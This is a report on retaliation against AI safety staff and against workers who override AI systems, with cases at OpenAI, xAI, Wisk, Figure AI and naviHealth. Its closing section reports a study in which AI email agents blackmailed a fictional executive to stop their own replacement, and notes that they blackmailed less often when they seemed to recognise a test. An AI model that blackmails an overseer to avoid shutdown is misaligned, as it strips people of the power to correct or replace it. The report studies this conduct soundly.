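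None of the three received a written explanation of what information they had allegedly mishandled. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and thezvi, who is sceptical of OpenAI, accepts that legal and ethical constraints may prevent the company from explaining itself in public. But privacy does not explain why it would withhold the reasons from the three researchers. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to them directly and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual". Employers often avoid giving written reasons because a former employee can use them in court, so the lack of a letter is weak evidence of pretext. Without one, though, the three cannot answer a specific charge.

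OpenAI has never publicly described the breach that it says goes "beyond" the letter. The three researchers had mentioned rumours inside the company about a "board-level memo" that someone had shared. They wrote that nobody had raised it with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. It is unknown whether OpenAI was referring to this memo. In October the company also spoke of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, again without giving details.

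### What would separate a pretext from a real breach

In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, the podcaster Wiblin argues that the dismissals looked pretextual because OpenAI dismissed all three researchers at the same hour, yet the reasons they reported were weak and differed from person to person. That is suspicious, but a leak investigation could also explain it. Examining several people's phones and accounts can turn up a different offence for each, and simultaneous meetings would stop one suspect from warning another.

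A comparison with other staff would be more informative. Investigators also questioned other employees, and if any of them used Signal with outsiders but kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. The company's case would be stronger if it had also dismissed, for similar breaches, people with no record of safety advocacy. Because of the promise to forgive good-faith mistakes, OpenAI would also have to show why it rejected the three researchers' claim that they made, at most, mistakes of that kind.

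The timing is ambiguous. The dismissals came about a month after METR's report and less than three weeks after Altman promised access for evaluators. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's commitment. But the leak story had also appeared a month before the dismissals, and an investigation that began in September would naturally end around then.

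All three had also publicly criticised the pace or safety of AI while OpenAI employed them. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI's tolerance of such posts is evidence that it did not dismiss people simply for being critical. It is weaker evidence against Korbak's own theory that the company dismissed him for months of internal warnings about monitorability, because a limit on model designs could harm OpenAI much more than a hostile post.

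OpenAI has not said who chose dismissal over a warning. Security staff ran the investigation, and the head of safety told Korbak about the dismissal. The decision would look worse if the person who made it had argued with the researchers about METR's access or Astra's design than if that person knew nothing of those arguments.

OpenAI's leaders may also have sincerely believed a false accusation. In late October Balesni wrote that part of him hoped it had been only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". In that case the stated reason would be the real one, but the three would still have lost their jobs over a false accusation, and their colleagues would have as much to fear as if the reason had been a pretext.

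Even proof that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext might not make the dismissals illegal. If Charlie Bullock's reading of California law is right, the outcome could depend on whether OpenAI dismissed the researchers for their internal warnings, which the law may protect, or for their contact with METR and Greenblatt, which it probably does not.

### What has happened since October

Most of the evidence about the effect on colleagues comes from the three researchers themselves. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang wrote that people at OpenAI were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three. Some former employees reacted similarly, including Pamela Mishkin, who warned staff at every AI company that they could lose their jobs at any moment. OpenAI's leaders described internal debate as daily, spirited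 and often highly critical. Current staff had said almost nothing in public by mid-October. They may have been afraid, but people at any company seldom comment on a colleague's dismissal.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

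The lawmakers cited a New York Times report that two other employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings in its reply to an earlier letter from Casar. The lawmakers asked for new answers by 13 November. As of early December, no public reply from OpenAI or lawsuit by the three researchers appears to have surfaced.

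On 16 November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames an internal culture that put growth and speed before safety, and alleges that the company broke its internal policies. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention the dismissals, but because the suit concerns OpenAI's safety culture, it could force the company to hand over records of how it treated staff who raised safety concerns.

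The three had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but it did not. On the day of California's lawsuit, OpenAI announced the agreements with METR, Apollo and two other evaluators, even though METR had by then hired Greenblatt. The researchers still see the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack, and METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

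OpenAI also limits whom its evaluators may talk to. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, one of the evaluators, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other staff. The rule partly meets the researchers' request for clear lines, since employees now know which conversations the company permits. But an unapproved employee cannot tell Apollo about a problem without OpenAI finding out. Wang had worried in October that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

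## What do other dismissed AI staff allege?

The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 have apparently not sued, so no court has examined the company's reasons. Three other workers have sued their former employers in California since November 2025: an engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, a software manager at the air taxi maker Wisk Aero, and the head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI. All three say their employers dismissed them shortly after they raised safety concerns. An OpenAI executive who opposed erotic content in ChatGPT also disputes the reason for her dismissal, but she doesn't appear to have sued.

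Much of what follows comes from complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. The worker's lawyers write them, choosing facts that help their client, and the employer can contest every allegation later.

### Devin Kim's warnings about Grok

Kim, a software engineer, joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. His lawyers write in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint* (2026) that he insisted on speaking to the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks, before accepting the job. He built tools that staff used to collect training data and study how models behave. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead its research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder.

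Kim alleges that he started complaining about safety that same month. In January 2025 he warned Hendrycks and Ba that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give people usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons. In June he began a project with Hendrycks on whether Grok treated racial groups differently, and he says he told Ba directly that the model was biased. In July he proposed strengthening the tests for biological risk and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions.

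On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed bad code. Kim blames the company for giving Grok clumsy instructions to counteract a supposed political bias instead of fixing the model's underlying bias. He then moved to the safety team full time, and in August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model.

According to Kim, Ba said in autumn 2024 that "AI will kill us all anyway" and that he wanted to create superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as fast as possible. When Kim, Hendrycks and others asked for more safeguards, Ba allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". Kim says Ba was unconcerned by the suggestion that Grok might help someone develop anthrax. Kim also accuses Ba of misrepresenting a coding model in August 2025 to avoid tests required by European law, until Musk intervened.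 Kim's lawyers cite no email or recording of the alleged remarks, so a jury might have to decide whether to believe Kim or Ba.

### Kim's dismissal and the reasons for it

On Friday 12 September 2025, Kim updated Musk on the safety project. According to Kim, Musk said that he had asked Ba to name a single rubric (a scoring guide) that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba couldn't. Kim planned to present his findings to the company's leaders the following week.

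On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out", and said they should go their "separate ways". Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call, told him he was fired, and then left the room. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back, but Musk did not reply.

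Kim's lawyers say that Ba "made and rescinded a series of false accusations" in the meeting, but they don't say what he accused Kim of. The other evidence of changing reasons is second-hand. Hendrycks called Kim later that night and told him that Ba had kept changing his explanation when the two of them argued about the dismissal. Hendrycks could testify to this himself, which would matter a great deal, but xAI would probably point out that Kim is now president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks co-founded.

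The timing does not clearly favour either side. Kim had complained for nine months, and seven months in, the company let him move to safety work full time, which is hard to reconcile with an intent to punish dissent. However, he had just shown his work to Musk, who by Kim's account doubted Ba's competence. Ba may have wanted to stop the presentation because it would expose dangers he had ignored. He may also have resented a subordinate with direct access to Musk, or thought the project was poor. Only the first motive clearly fits a law against retaliation for disclosures.

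### The five claims against xAI

Kim filed his suit in the Santa Clara County Superior Court on 9 June 2026. It makes five claims:

1. Retaliation under section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute.
2. Retaliation under section 98.6(a) of the same code, which his lawyers say protects the same conduct.
3. Wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. A dismissal can be unlawful under this rule if it undermines a policy that the state has written into its laws.
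4. Unfair competition, on the theory that punishing whistleblowers is an unlawful business practice that harms law-abiding competitors.
5. Breach of the covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in every contract not to deprive the other side of its benefits.

In his fifth claim, Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his shares from vesting, but he gives neither an amount nor a vesting date. The allegation would be more plausible if a large block of shares had been due to vest within weeks. Companies commonly cancel unvested shares when anyone leaves, so the claim depends on proving why xAI dismissed him.

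The two retaliation claims face a different problem, because Kim has to connect his warnings to violations of law. SB 53 was not yet in force when he lost his job. For his warnings about weapons, his lawyers cite a federal ban on giving people weapons instructions, but that ban applies when the person giving them knows that the recipient intends violence, and a company whose chatbot answers strangers rarely knows this. For his warnings about bias, they quote a California provision that nobody "should be discriminated against" in the use of AI systems, which reads more like a principle than a prohibition. They also argue that xAI misled consumers by presenting Grok as safe and unbiased. That may be their most conventional argument, since misdescribing any product can break consumer law. Kim has to prove that he had reasonable cause to believe xAI broke one of these laws, not that it actually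 did.

Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 and took on its liabilities, immediately responded to Reuters, according to its report in Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Ba left xAI that February, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. No answer from the companies or ruling in the case appears to have become public by early December.

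Kim sued three days before SpaceX's planned stock market listing, when bad publicity could hurt the company most. The timing may have been tactical, but it has no bearing on whether his account is true. xAI might also point to a cheerful post about his time there that he published in October 2025. LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims* reproduces part of the post, which begins "September was my last month at xAI!" and praises the tools his team built. People often write this way after a dismissal because they need another job, so the post is weak evidence against him.

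### Briahna O'Neill and the air taxi software

O'Neill managed software engineers at Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing a pilotless four-seat electric air taxi. On 29 June 2026, she sued Wisk and Boeing in the same court as Kim, alleging that Wisk dismissed her for objecting to cuts in software testing.

It is debatable whether this is an AI case. Painter (2025) called the aircraft autonomous in testimony to the House transportation committee. OECD's *Whistleblower Sues Boeing's Wisk Over Rushed AI Air Taxi Software Testing*, an automatically generated entry in an international monitor of AI incidents, counts the aircraft's software as AI because the aircraft is autonomous. But O'Neill's allegations are about disorganised code and skipped tests, which could also arise with a piloted aircraft, and news reports of her suit do not mention machine learning. Her case is still relevant because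 the dispute was over whether software that would replace a pilot was ready to fly.

*Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026), by the aviation news service AIN, gives the most detailed account. In 2024 O'Neill's team began connecting the aircraft's flight and navigation software to the ground software. She alleges that the flight software team had done no unit testing (checking each piece of code separately). By January 2025 the flight software had roughly 1,200 known defects, compared with 12 to 15 in her own team's ground software. DO-178C, an aviation standard recognised by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), requires unit testing and an investigation into the cause of each defect.

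Wisk wanted the first flight in May 2025. O'Neill proposed a longer testing schedule, but the chief technology officer allegedly would not authorise it. In March the senior director in charge of the flight software told her that Wisk did not have "the luxury of waiting another two weeks". Another executive proposed hiring 100 engineers and running extra shifts, but by O'Neill's account the company decided to test less instead.

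O'Neill filed one internal safety report in February and another on 19 March. Two days later she spoke to the head of safety. Wisk dismissed her on 31 March. Her manager said she had created an "environment that hinders collaboration" and delayed the programme.

The second part of that explanation overlaps with her concern. If the delays were the extra weeks she wanted for testing, Wisk came close to giving her objection as the reason for dismissing her. If she had mismanaged work unrelated to testing, the explanation could be legitimate. Her team's records should show which delays the manager meant. The aircraft flew in December, seven months late. The delay fits her warning that the software was not ready, but it could have had other causes.

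Wisk might argue that the testing standard did not yet apply to it. One of its executives told AIN in March 2026 that the current prototypes lacked the oversight and documentation required of aircraft that conform to FAA rules. But O'Neill's whistleblower claim may require only a reasonable belief that Wisk was breaking the rules, and a separate claim concerns unsafe working conditions.

She also has evidence from other employees. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Wisk, Boeing’s air taxi firm, rushed software testing, ex-employee claims*, a senior engineer warned the chief executive at the time that "our software is in a terrible state". After her dismissal, colleagues wrote to defend her leadership and said they feared others would stop raising safety concerns. They wrote long before the lawsuit, and the engineer's message supports her description of the software, though colleagues loyal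 to a popular manager can be wrong about why she lost her job.

O'Neill also alleges sex discrimination and retaliation linked to her pregnancy and maternity leave. She says Wisk delayed her promotion after promoting a less qualified man, and that a male director who had cursed at a previous chief executive was only encouraged to get help with his anger. The director's treatment could help her show that Wisk was unusually harsh with her. But it could also lead the jury to see sex discrimination as the motive, so she could win on that claim without proving that Wisk punished her for her safety reports.

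Wisk declined to comment to AIN because of the litigation, and Boeing declined too. O'Neill argues that Boeing is jointly responsible because it exercised significant control over Wisk. The court had scheduled a case management conference, a meeting to plan the next steps, for 2 December 2026.

### Robert Gruendel and the humanoid robots

Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. They run on the company's own AI system, which learns from demonstrations and can adapt to unfamiliar situations. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) describes the suit he filed in federal court in Northern California on 21 November 2025, alleging that executives dismissed several of his concerns because they wanted to get a robot to market quickly.

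Gruendel's main warning to executives was that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. In impact tests on 28 July 2025, a robot exerted about twenty times the force at which a person feels pain, according to DigiconAsia. In an analysis of his suit, the law firm DDG also mentions a near miss with one of the robots and writes that Figure dismissed him on 2 September, days after he put his warnings in writing.

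*Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could 'fracture a human skull'* (Ngo, 2025) reports that, according to Gruendel, Figure told him its business direction had changed. After he sued, the company said it had dismissed him for poor performance. A changed explanation is a standard sign of pretext, but managers sometimes give a polite reason when they fire someone for poor performance, then have to state the real one when that person sues. Gruendel's personnel file should help show which happened here, since he says he had a good review only weeks before his dismissal, according to the blogger Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. If that review exists, Figure will have to explain what went wrong in the weeks after it.

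Like Kim, Gruendel relies on sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code and on public policy. Section 98.6 can give him an early advantage, because the law presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses a worker within 90 days of a protected complaint. The employer can rebut that presumption with a legitimate reason. There appears to have been no ruling as of early December 2026.

### The OpenAI executive who opposed "adult mode"

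In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would produce erotica for adults whose age OpenAI had verified. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the plan. The company dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence.

OpenAI says Beiermeister discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex. She told The Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised, and it praised her contributions.

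In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) present her dismissal as part of a pattern. They write that it came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising child-safety concerns, but acknowledge that "almost no one can prove her firing was retaliation". They add that the uncertainty is itself a message to those who still work there. That point is sound, but the uncertainty also means OpenAI's account could be true.

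OpenAI's stated reason is more specific than those Wisk and Figure gave. A colleague's complaint should have led to a statement, and possibly an investigation with witnesses. OpenAI's records could show whether the colleague complained before Beiermeister opposed adult mode, whether the company interviewed her and whether it dismissed others for similar conduct. None of these records are public, and the company has a duty to protect the colleague's privacy.

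An advisory council on well-being had also asked OpenAI to reconsider the feature, and in March 2026 the company shelved it indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). These objections suggest that her concerns were reasonable, but they don't help explain her dismissal. They might even count slightly against the idea that OpenAI punished people for criticizing the feature, since no reports have emerged of other critics losing their jobs over it.

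### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Similar disputes predate today's chatbots. In 2020 Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with colleagues on the risks of large language models, the technology behind those chatbots. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it. She set conditions for staying, and in December the company replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI work, said the paper had ignored relevant research and did not meet the company's standard for publication. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest letter.

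### Comparing the cases

| Person and employer | Role | Concern | Form of pressure | Employer's stated reason | Legal stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin Kim, xAI | Led research tools, then worked on safety | Weapons help and racial bias in Grok | Dismissal and loss of unearned equity | Safety project "not working out"; other reasons later, by Kim's account | State suit filed June 2026; no known ruling |
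| Briahna O'Neill, Wisk | Software engineering manager | Cuts to tests of flight software | Deadline pressure, then dismissal | Hindering collaboration and causing delays | State suit filed June 2026; conference set for 2 December |
| Robert Gruendel, Figure AI | Head of product safety | Robots strong enough to fracture a skull | Dismissal | Change in business direction, later poor performance | Federal suit filed November 2025; no known ruling |
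| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI | Vice president of product policy | Erotic content and child safety | Dismissal | Sex discrimination against a male colleague | No known suit |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Co-leader of the Ethical AI team | Risks of large language models | Order to withdraw a paper, then a disputed exit | Resignation | No known suit |

In four of the five cases, the employer was about to launch a product or was racing competitors, and the worker wanted something that would take time or limit the product. That makes a motive for retaliation plausible, but people who work on safety at technology companies are normally in this situation, including the many who object and keep their jobs.

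Nobody has published a count of the AI workers who have raised concerns. Without one, it is impossible to tell whether they are more likely to lose their jobs than similar workers who have not. If five employees lost their jobs after objecting to a launch, the newspaper coverage would look the same whether 10 or 1,000 had objected.

The public cases are also unrepresentative. A worker who sues has to find a lawyer and accept that future employers will read about the dispute. Workers who can't do both, or who settle in return for silence, don't appear in the table, so it may undercount retaliation. There is a bias in the other direction too. Under at-will employment, a worker fired for poor performance usually has no claim. If the same worker once raised a safety concern, a retaliation suit may be the only one available, which gives some plaintiffs an incentive to exaggerate how much the concern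 mattered.

A short gap between a warning and a dismissal is also weaker evidence of retaliation for safety staff than for others, because warnings are part of their job. If a safety engineer sends one critical memo a month, even a dismissal unrelated to the memos will come, on average, about two weeks after the latest one. This weakens the timing argument for Kim, who complained repeatedly, and possibly for Gruendel. It matters less for O'Neill, who filed only two formal reports and lost her job 12 days after the second.

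Judging by what is public, O'Neill also has the best documents, because her colleagues described the state of the software in writing at the time. Gruendel's case depends on his written warnings and his performance review, while much of Kim's depends on private conversations with Ba and on Hendrycks's testimony. Beiermeister's supporters have little evidence beyond the timing of the dismissal.

Courts could test the claims in the three lawsuits by making the companies hand over internal messages and requiring managers to testify under oath. Many employment suits settle before that happens, though. A settlement might compensate the worker, but the employer would usually admit nothing, and the reasons for the dismissal would remain in dispute.

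## How is pressure put on staff once an AI system is in use?

Most of the workers in the recent lawsuits objected while their employers were still trying to release a product. Once a system is in use, a nurse or claims reviewer may overrule it several times a day as a routine part of the job, and each decision is usually too small for a newspaper story or a whistleblower case. An employer that wants fewer of these decisions can set a target without dismissing anyone. Staff may also face pressure from outsiders who want to use their access and, so far mainly in simulations, from the AI system itself.

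### The naviHealth targets

The best-documented case comes from American health insurance. naviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for Medicare Advantage plans, the private insurance that the US government funds as an alternative to traditional Medicare. UnitedHealth, the largest insurer in that market, bought naviHealth in 2020. It renamed the business Home & Community Care in 2024, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a new patient will need in a nursing home by comparing them with a database of six million earlier patients.

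A 2023 investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, examined naviHealth using internal documents and interviews with former staff. naviHealth's case managers gathered a patient's records, ran the algorithm and recommended whether the insurer should keep paying. A company doctor made the final decision. In 2022 naviHealth told case managers to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

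A training document told case managers to cite the algorithm's comparison with similar patients if a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" Supervisors tracked how many patients appealed against each case manager's denials. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, said her supervisor told her that her number of appeals was too high.

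A narrow target turns an algorithm's advice into something close to an order. naviHealth calculated the deviation across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay 101. Suppose one of them needs ten more days of intravenous antibiotics. The case manager can still recommend the extension, but she has only one day to spare, so to meet the target the other nine patients must leave a total of nine days early.

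Chance makes the target even harder to meet. One case manager whom STAT observed had 27 patients. If, for illustration, the algorithm predicts 17 days for each, the predicted total is 27 × 17 = 459 days, and a 1% target allows 4.6 extra. If actual stays average 17 days with a standard deviation of five, the actual total has a standard deviation of 5 × √27, or about 26 days. A case manager who let every patient stay exactly as long as necessary would then miss the 1% target about 43% of the time, and the old 3% target about 30% of the time. The only dependable way to meet the 1% target is to move some patients out early.

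Across a whole company these random differences cancel out, so a 1% deviation would be meaningful to executives. naviHealth's spokesperson said the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that the company did not use it to judge an employee in isolation or apply it to an individual patient's care. But STAT obtained one case manager's 2023 goals, which included the target, and a presentation that tracked a group of case managers against it month by month.

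UnitedHealth said it was "false" that it gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. It said that medical directors make adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that it does not base reviews of employees "solely" on how closely they follow the algorithm. That wording does not rule out the target as one factor in reviews.

Staff who departed from the prediction weren't necessarily right. Nursing homes had long profited from keeping patients longer than necessary, and one former care coordinator supported the algorithm because patients usually want to go home and face fewer infections there. Several former employees blamed managers' use of the tool rather than the tool itself. But an estimate based on similar past patients will tend to be too short for someone sicker than they were, which is when a case manager's judgement matters most.

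naviHealth dismissed Lynch in spring 2023. By her own account, the reasons were missed performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and late paperwork, which she attributed to her caseload. The company had given her a performance plan and chances to improve. Her case is therefore poor evidence of retaliation in the usual sense. It also suggests a gap in the law, since a worker dismissed for missing a target may not have made any report that a whistleblower law would protect.

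### What the UnitedHealth lawsuit could reveal

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth and naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota on 14 November 2023, the day STAT published the targets. They allege that the company knew nH Predict had a 90% error rate, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. naviHealth said the suit had no merit and that the tool was only a guide.

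The 90% figure is the share of denials reversed among patients who appealed, as HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* explains. Only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to the complaint. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower. In June 2024 naviHealth denied 14% of the nursing home admission requests it handled, against 11% for insurers that did the work themselves, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The American Hospital Association notes that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures cover admissions rather than length of stay, so they don't measure the effect of the 1% target.

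Judge John Tunheim found that federal law displaced several of the families' claims but let their contract claims proceed. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. If case managers and doctors simply followed a date generated by a computer, the company may have broken that promise.

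In March 2026 the *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of employees who made recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The records go back to November 2017, so the families suing the company can compare how it treated employees before and after it began using nH Predict in July 2019. The magistrate judge refused a request for the disciplinary records of every naviHealth employee. The court has not yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to decide coverage.

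On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence. According to *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the families' request to represent a wider class and a trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates will probably slip, because at the September hearing the court moved one deadline and asked the parties to propose others.

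Since January 2024, Medicare's rules have required insurers to judge each patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare told STAT that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending care. This protects the patient's claim, but an insurer could comply on paper and still rate employees by how closely their cases match the prediction.

### Clinicians who overrule an alert

In hospitals, the dispute is usually about an AI system's warning or recommendation. Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, told The Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that flagged her patient for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. She thought it was wrong because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood results. Nurses could overrule the alert with a doctor's approval but risked discipline if they turned out to be wrong, so she took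 the blood sample the protocol required.

Liz Ortega, a California assemblymember, calls this position a "double bind" in Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575 rage against the machine*. A nurse who follows a bad recommendation may harm the patient and be held professionally responsible, while one who rejects a good recommendation may harm the patient and lose her job. The risks are not quite equal, because an override leaves a record with the nurse's name on it, whereas following the software looks like following procedure. Nobody appears to have counted how often hospitals punish nurses for overrides, but fear of punishment could change nurses' decisions even if punishment is rare.

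In 2026 the California Nurses Association, whose members picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI that September, sponsored two bills on the subject. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) covers the first, AB 1979, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September. From January 2027, health facilities and medical practices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed professionals keep their independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) explains that a violation counts as unprofessional conduct, and that the Medical Board and other professional boards can pursue it.

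The second bill, AB 2575, would have protected the nurse directly by prohibiting retaliation against workers for relying on an AI recommendation or refusing to rely on one, and by letting them complain to the state's labor commissioner. The nurses' union fact sheet, the California Nurses Association's *A.B. 2575* (2026), describes this as a right to exercise professional judgement without retaliation. The California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega) — Oppose* (2026) replies that hospitals use AI to assist clinicians, not to make care decisions. David Simon, the hospital association's spokesman, also objected that a clinician whose override harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega answered that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care.

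Newsom vetoed AB 2575 the same day he signed the first bill. The bill's test in AB 2575 was whether the punishment was "solely based on" the worker's decision about the AI. Newsom considered this test impractical, and he doubted that the labor commissioner had the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Workers would also have found the test hard to meet, because a hospital that disciplined a nurse for both an override and late paperwork could argue that the override was not the only reason.

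AB 1979 will therefore require a California nurse's employer to respect her judgement when she overrides an AI system, but it gives her no specific right to complain of retaliation if she is punished for doing so. If she is dismissed, she might argue that the dismissal undermined the policy behind the law, though no court can have tested that argument yet. Another new California law, SB 947, may help workers who are evaluated by software. From July 2027, employers in the state cannot discipline or dismiss someone based solely on an automated system's output, and a person must corroborate the decision with other evidence. It is unclear whether this would cover a target like naviHealth's, because nH Predict scored patients and managers then used those scores to measure staff.

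A U.S. Senate bill, the Right to Override Act, would protect clinicians, including those who are not employees, from adverse action for overriding or challenging an AI recommendation, according to Congress.wiki. The European Union requires employers to give the people who oversee high-risk AI systems the authority to do so.

### Threats from outside

An outsider may want access that only an AI company's employees have. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, and anyone who controls a release system may be able to release an altered model to millions of users. Breaking in over a network can be difficult, but an employee may already have the password.

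The 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer. Several target people, through bribing or extorting an employee or planting an accomplice among job applicants. The report advises companies to keep fewer copies of the weights and give fewer people access. This protects most staff, because they have no access a blackmailer could use, but it makes the few who do have access more valuable targets, which is one reason for requiring shared sign-off.

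Blackmail is particularly hard for an employee to report because asking the employer for help usually means revealing the secret. If the company is likely to dismiss her over the secret, she has a strong reason to give in. An employee with debts, an insecure visa or relatives living under a hostile government is easier to coerce for similar reasons.

No case of someone blackmailing an AI company's employee for model weights appears to have been publicly confirmed. Most of the threats known so far are of violence from people angry about AI. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a threat that the company linked to a man previously associated with an anti-AI protest group. In April 2026, police arrested a man suspected of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home and then making threats at OpenAI's headquarters. Neither threat seems to have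 been meant to change a particular safety decision, but such threats give evaluators a reason to avoid putting their names to unpopular decisions.

### Simulated blackmail by the system itself

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* tested how AI systems act when a person making a safety decision is in their way. In one scenario, a fictional executive named Kyle Johnson plans to replace his company's AI email agent at five o'clock that afternoon, unaware that it has read messages revealing his extramarital affair. In many runs, the agent emailed him and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement.

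Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, running the main scenario 100 times for each. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models did so far less often. OpenAI's o3, which had misunderstood the original scenario, blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs of an adapted version, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 1%.

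When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict between the agent's goal and the company's, the blackmail stopped. Either one alone could provoke it in some models. Direct instructions not to harm people or misuse personal information made blackmail less frequent but did not eliminate it.

These percentages are a poor guide to the risk a real manager faces. The researchers gave the model information about the affair and the deadline, along with a means of contact, and left it few other ways to avoid replacement. Real offices contain more irrelevant information and more ways to object. Some models' output also suggested that the scenario was a test. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which its output described the situation as real, and in under 7% of those in which its output described it as a test. The behaviour could therefore be more common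 in real use, although a model's output is uncertain evidence of what it believes. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such blackmail in actual use.

The company later reported that its models from Claude Haiku 4.5 (released in October 2025) onwards no longer blackmailed anyone in this test. This is progress on the original scenario, but the scenario had been public for months and newer models are often better at recognising tests, so the result is less reassuring than it appears.

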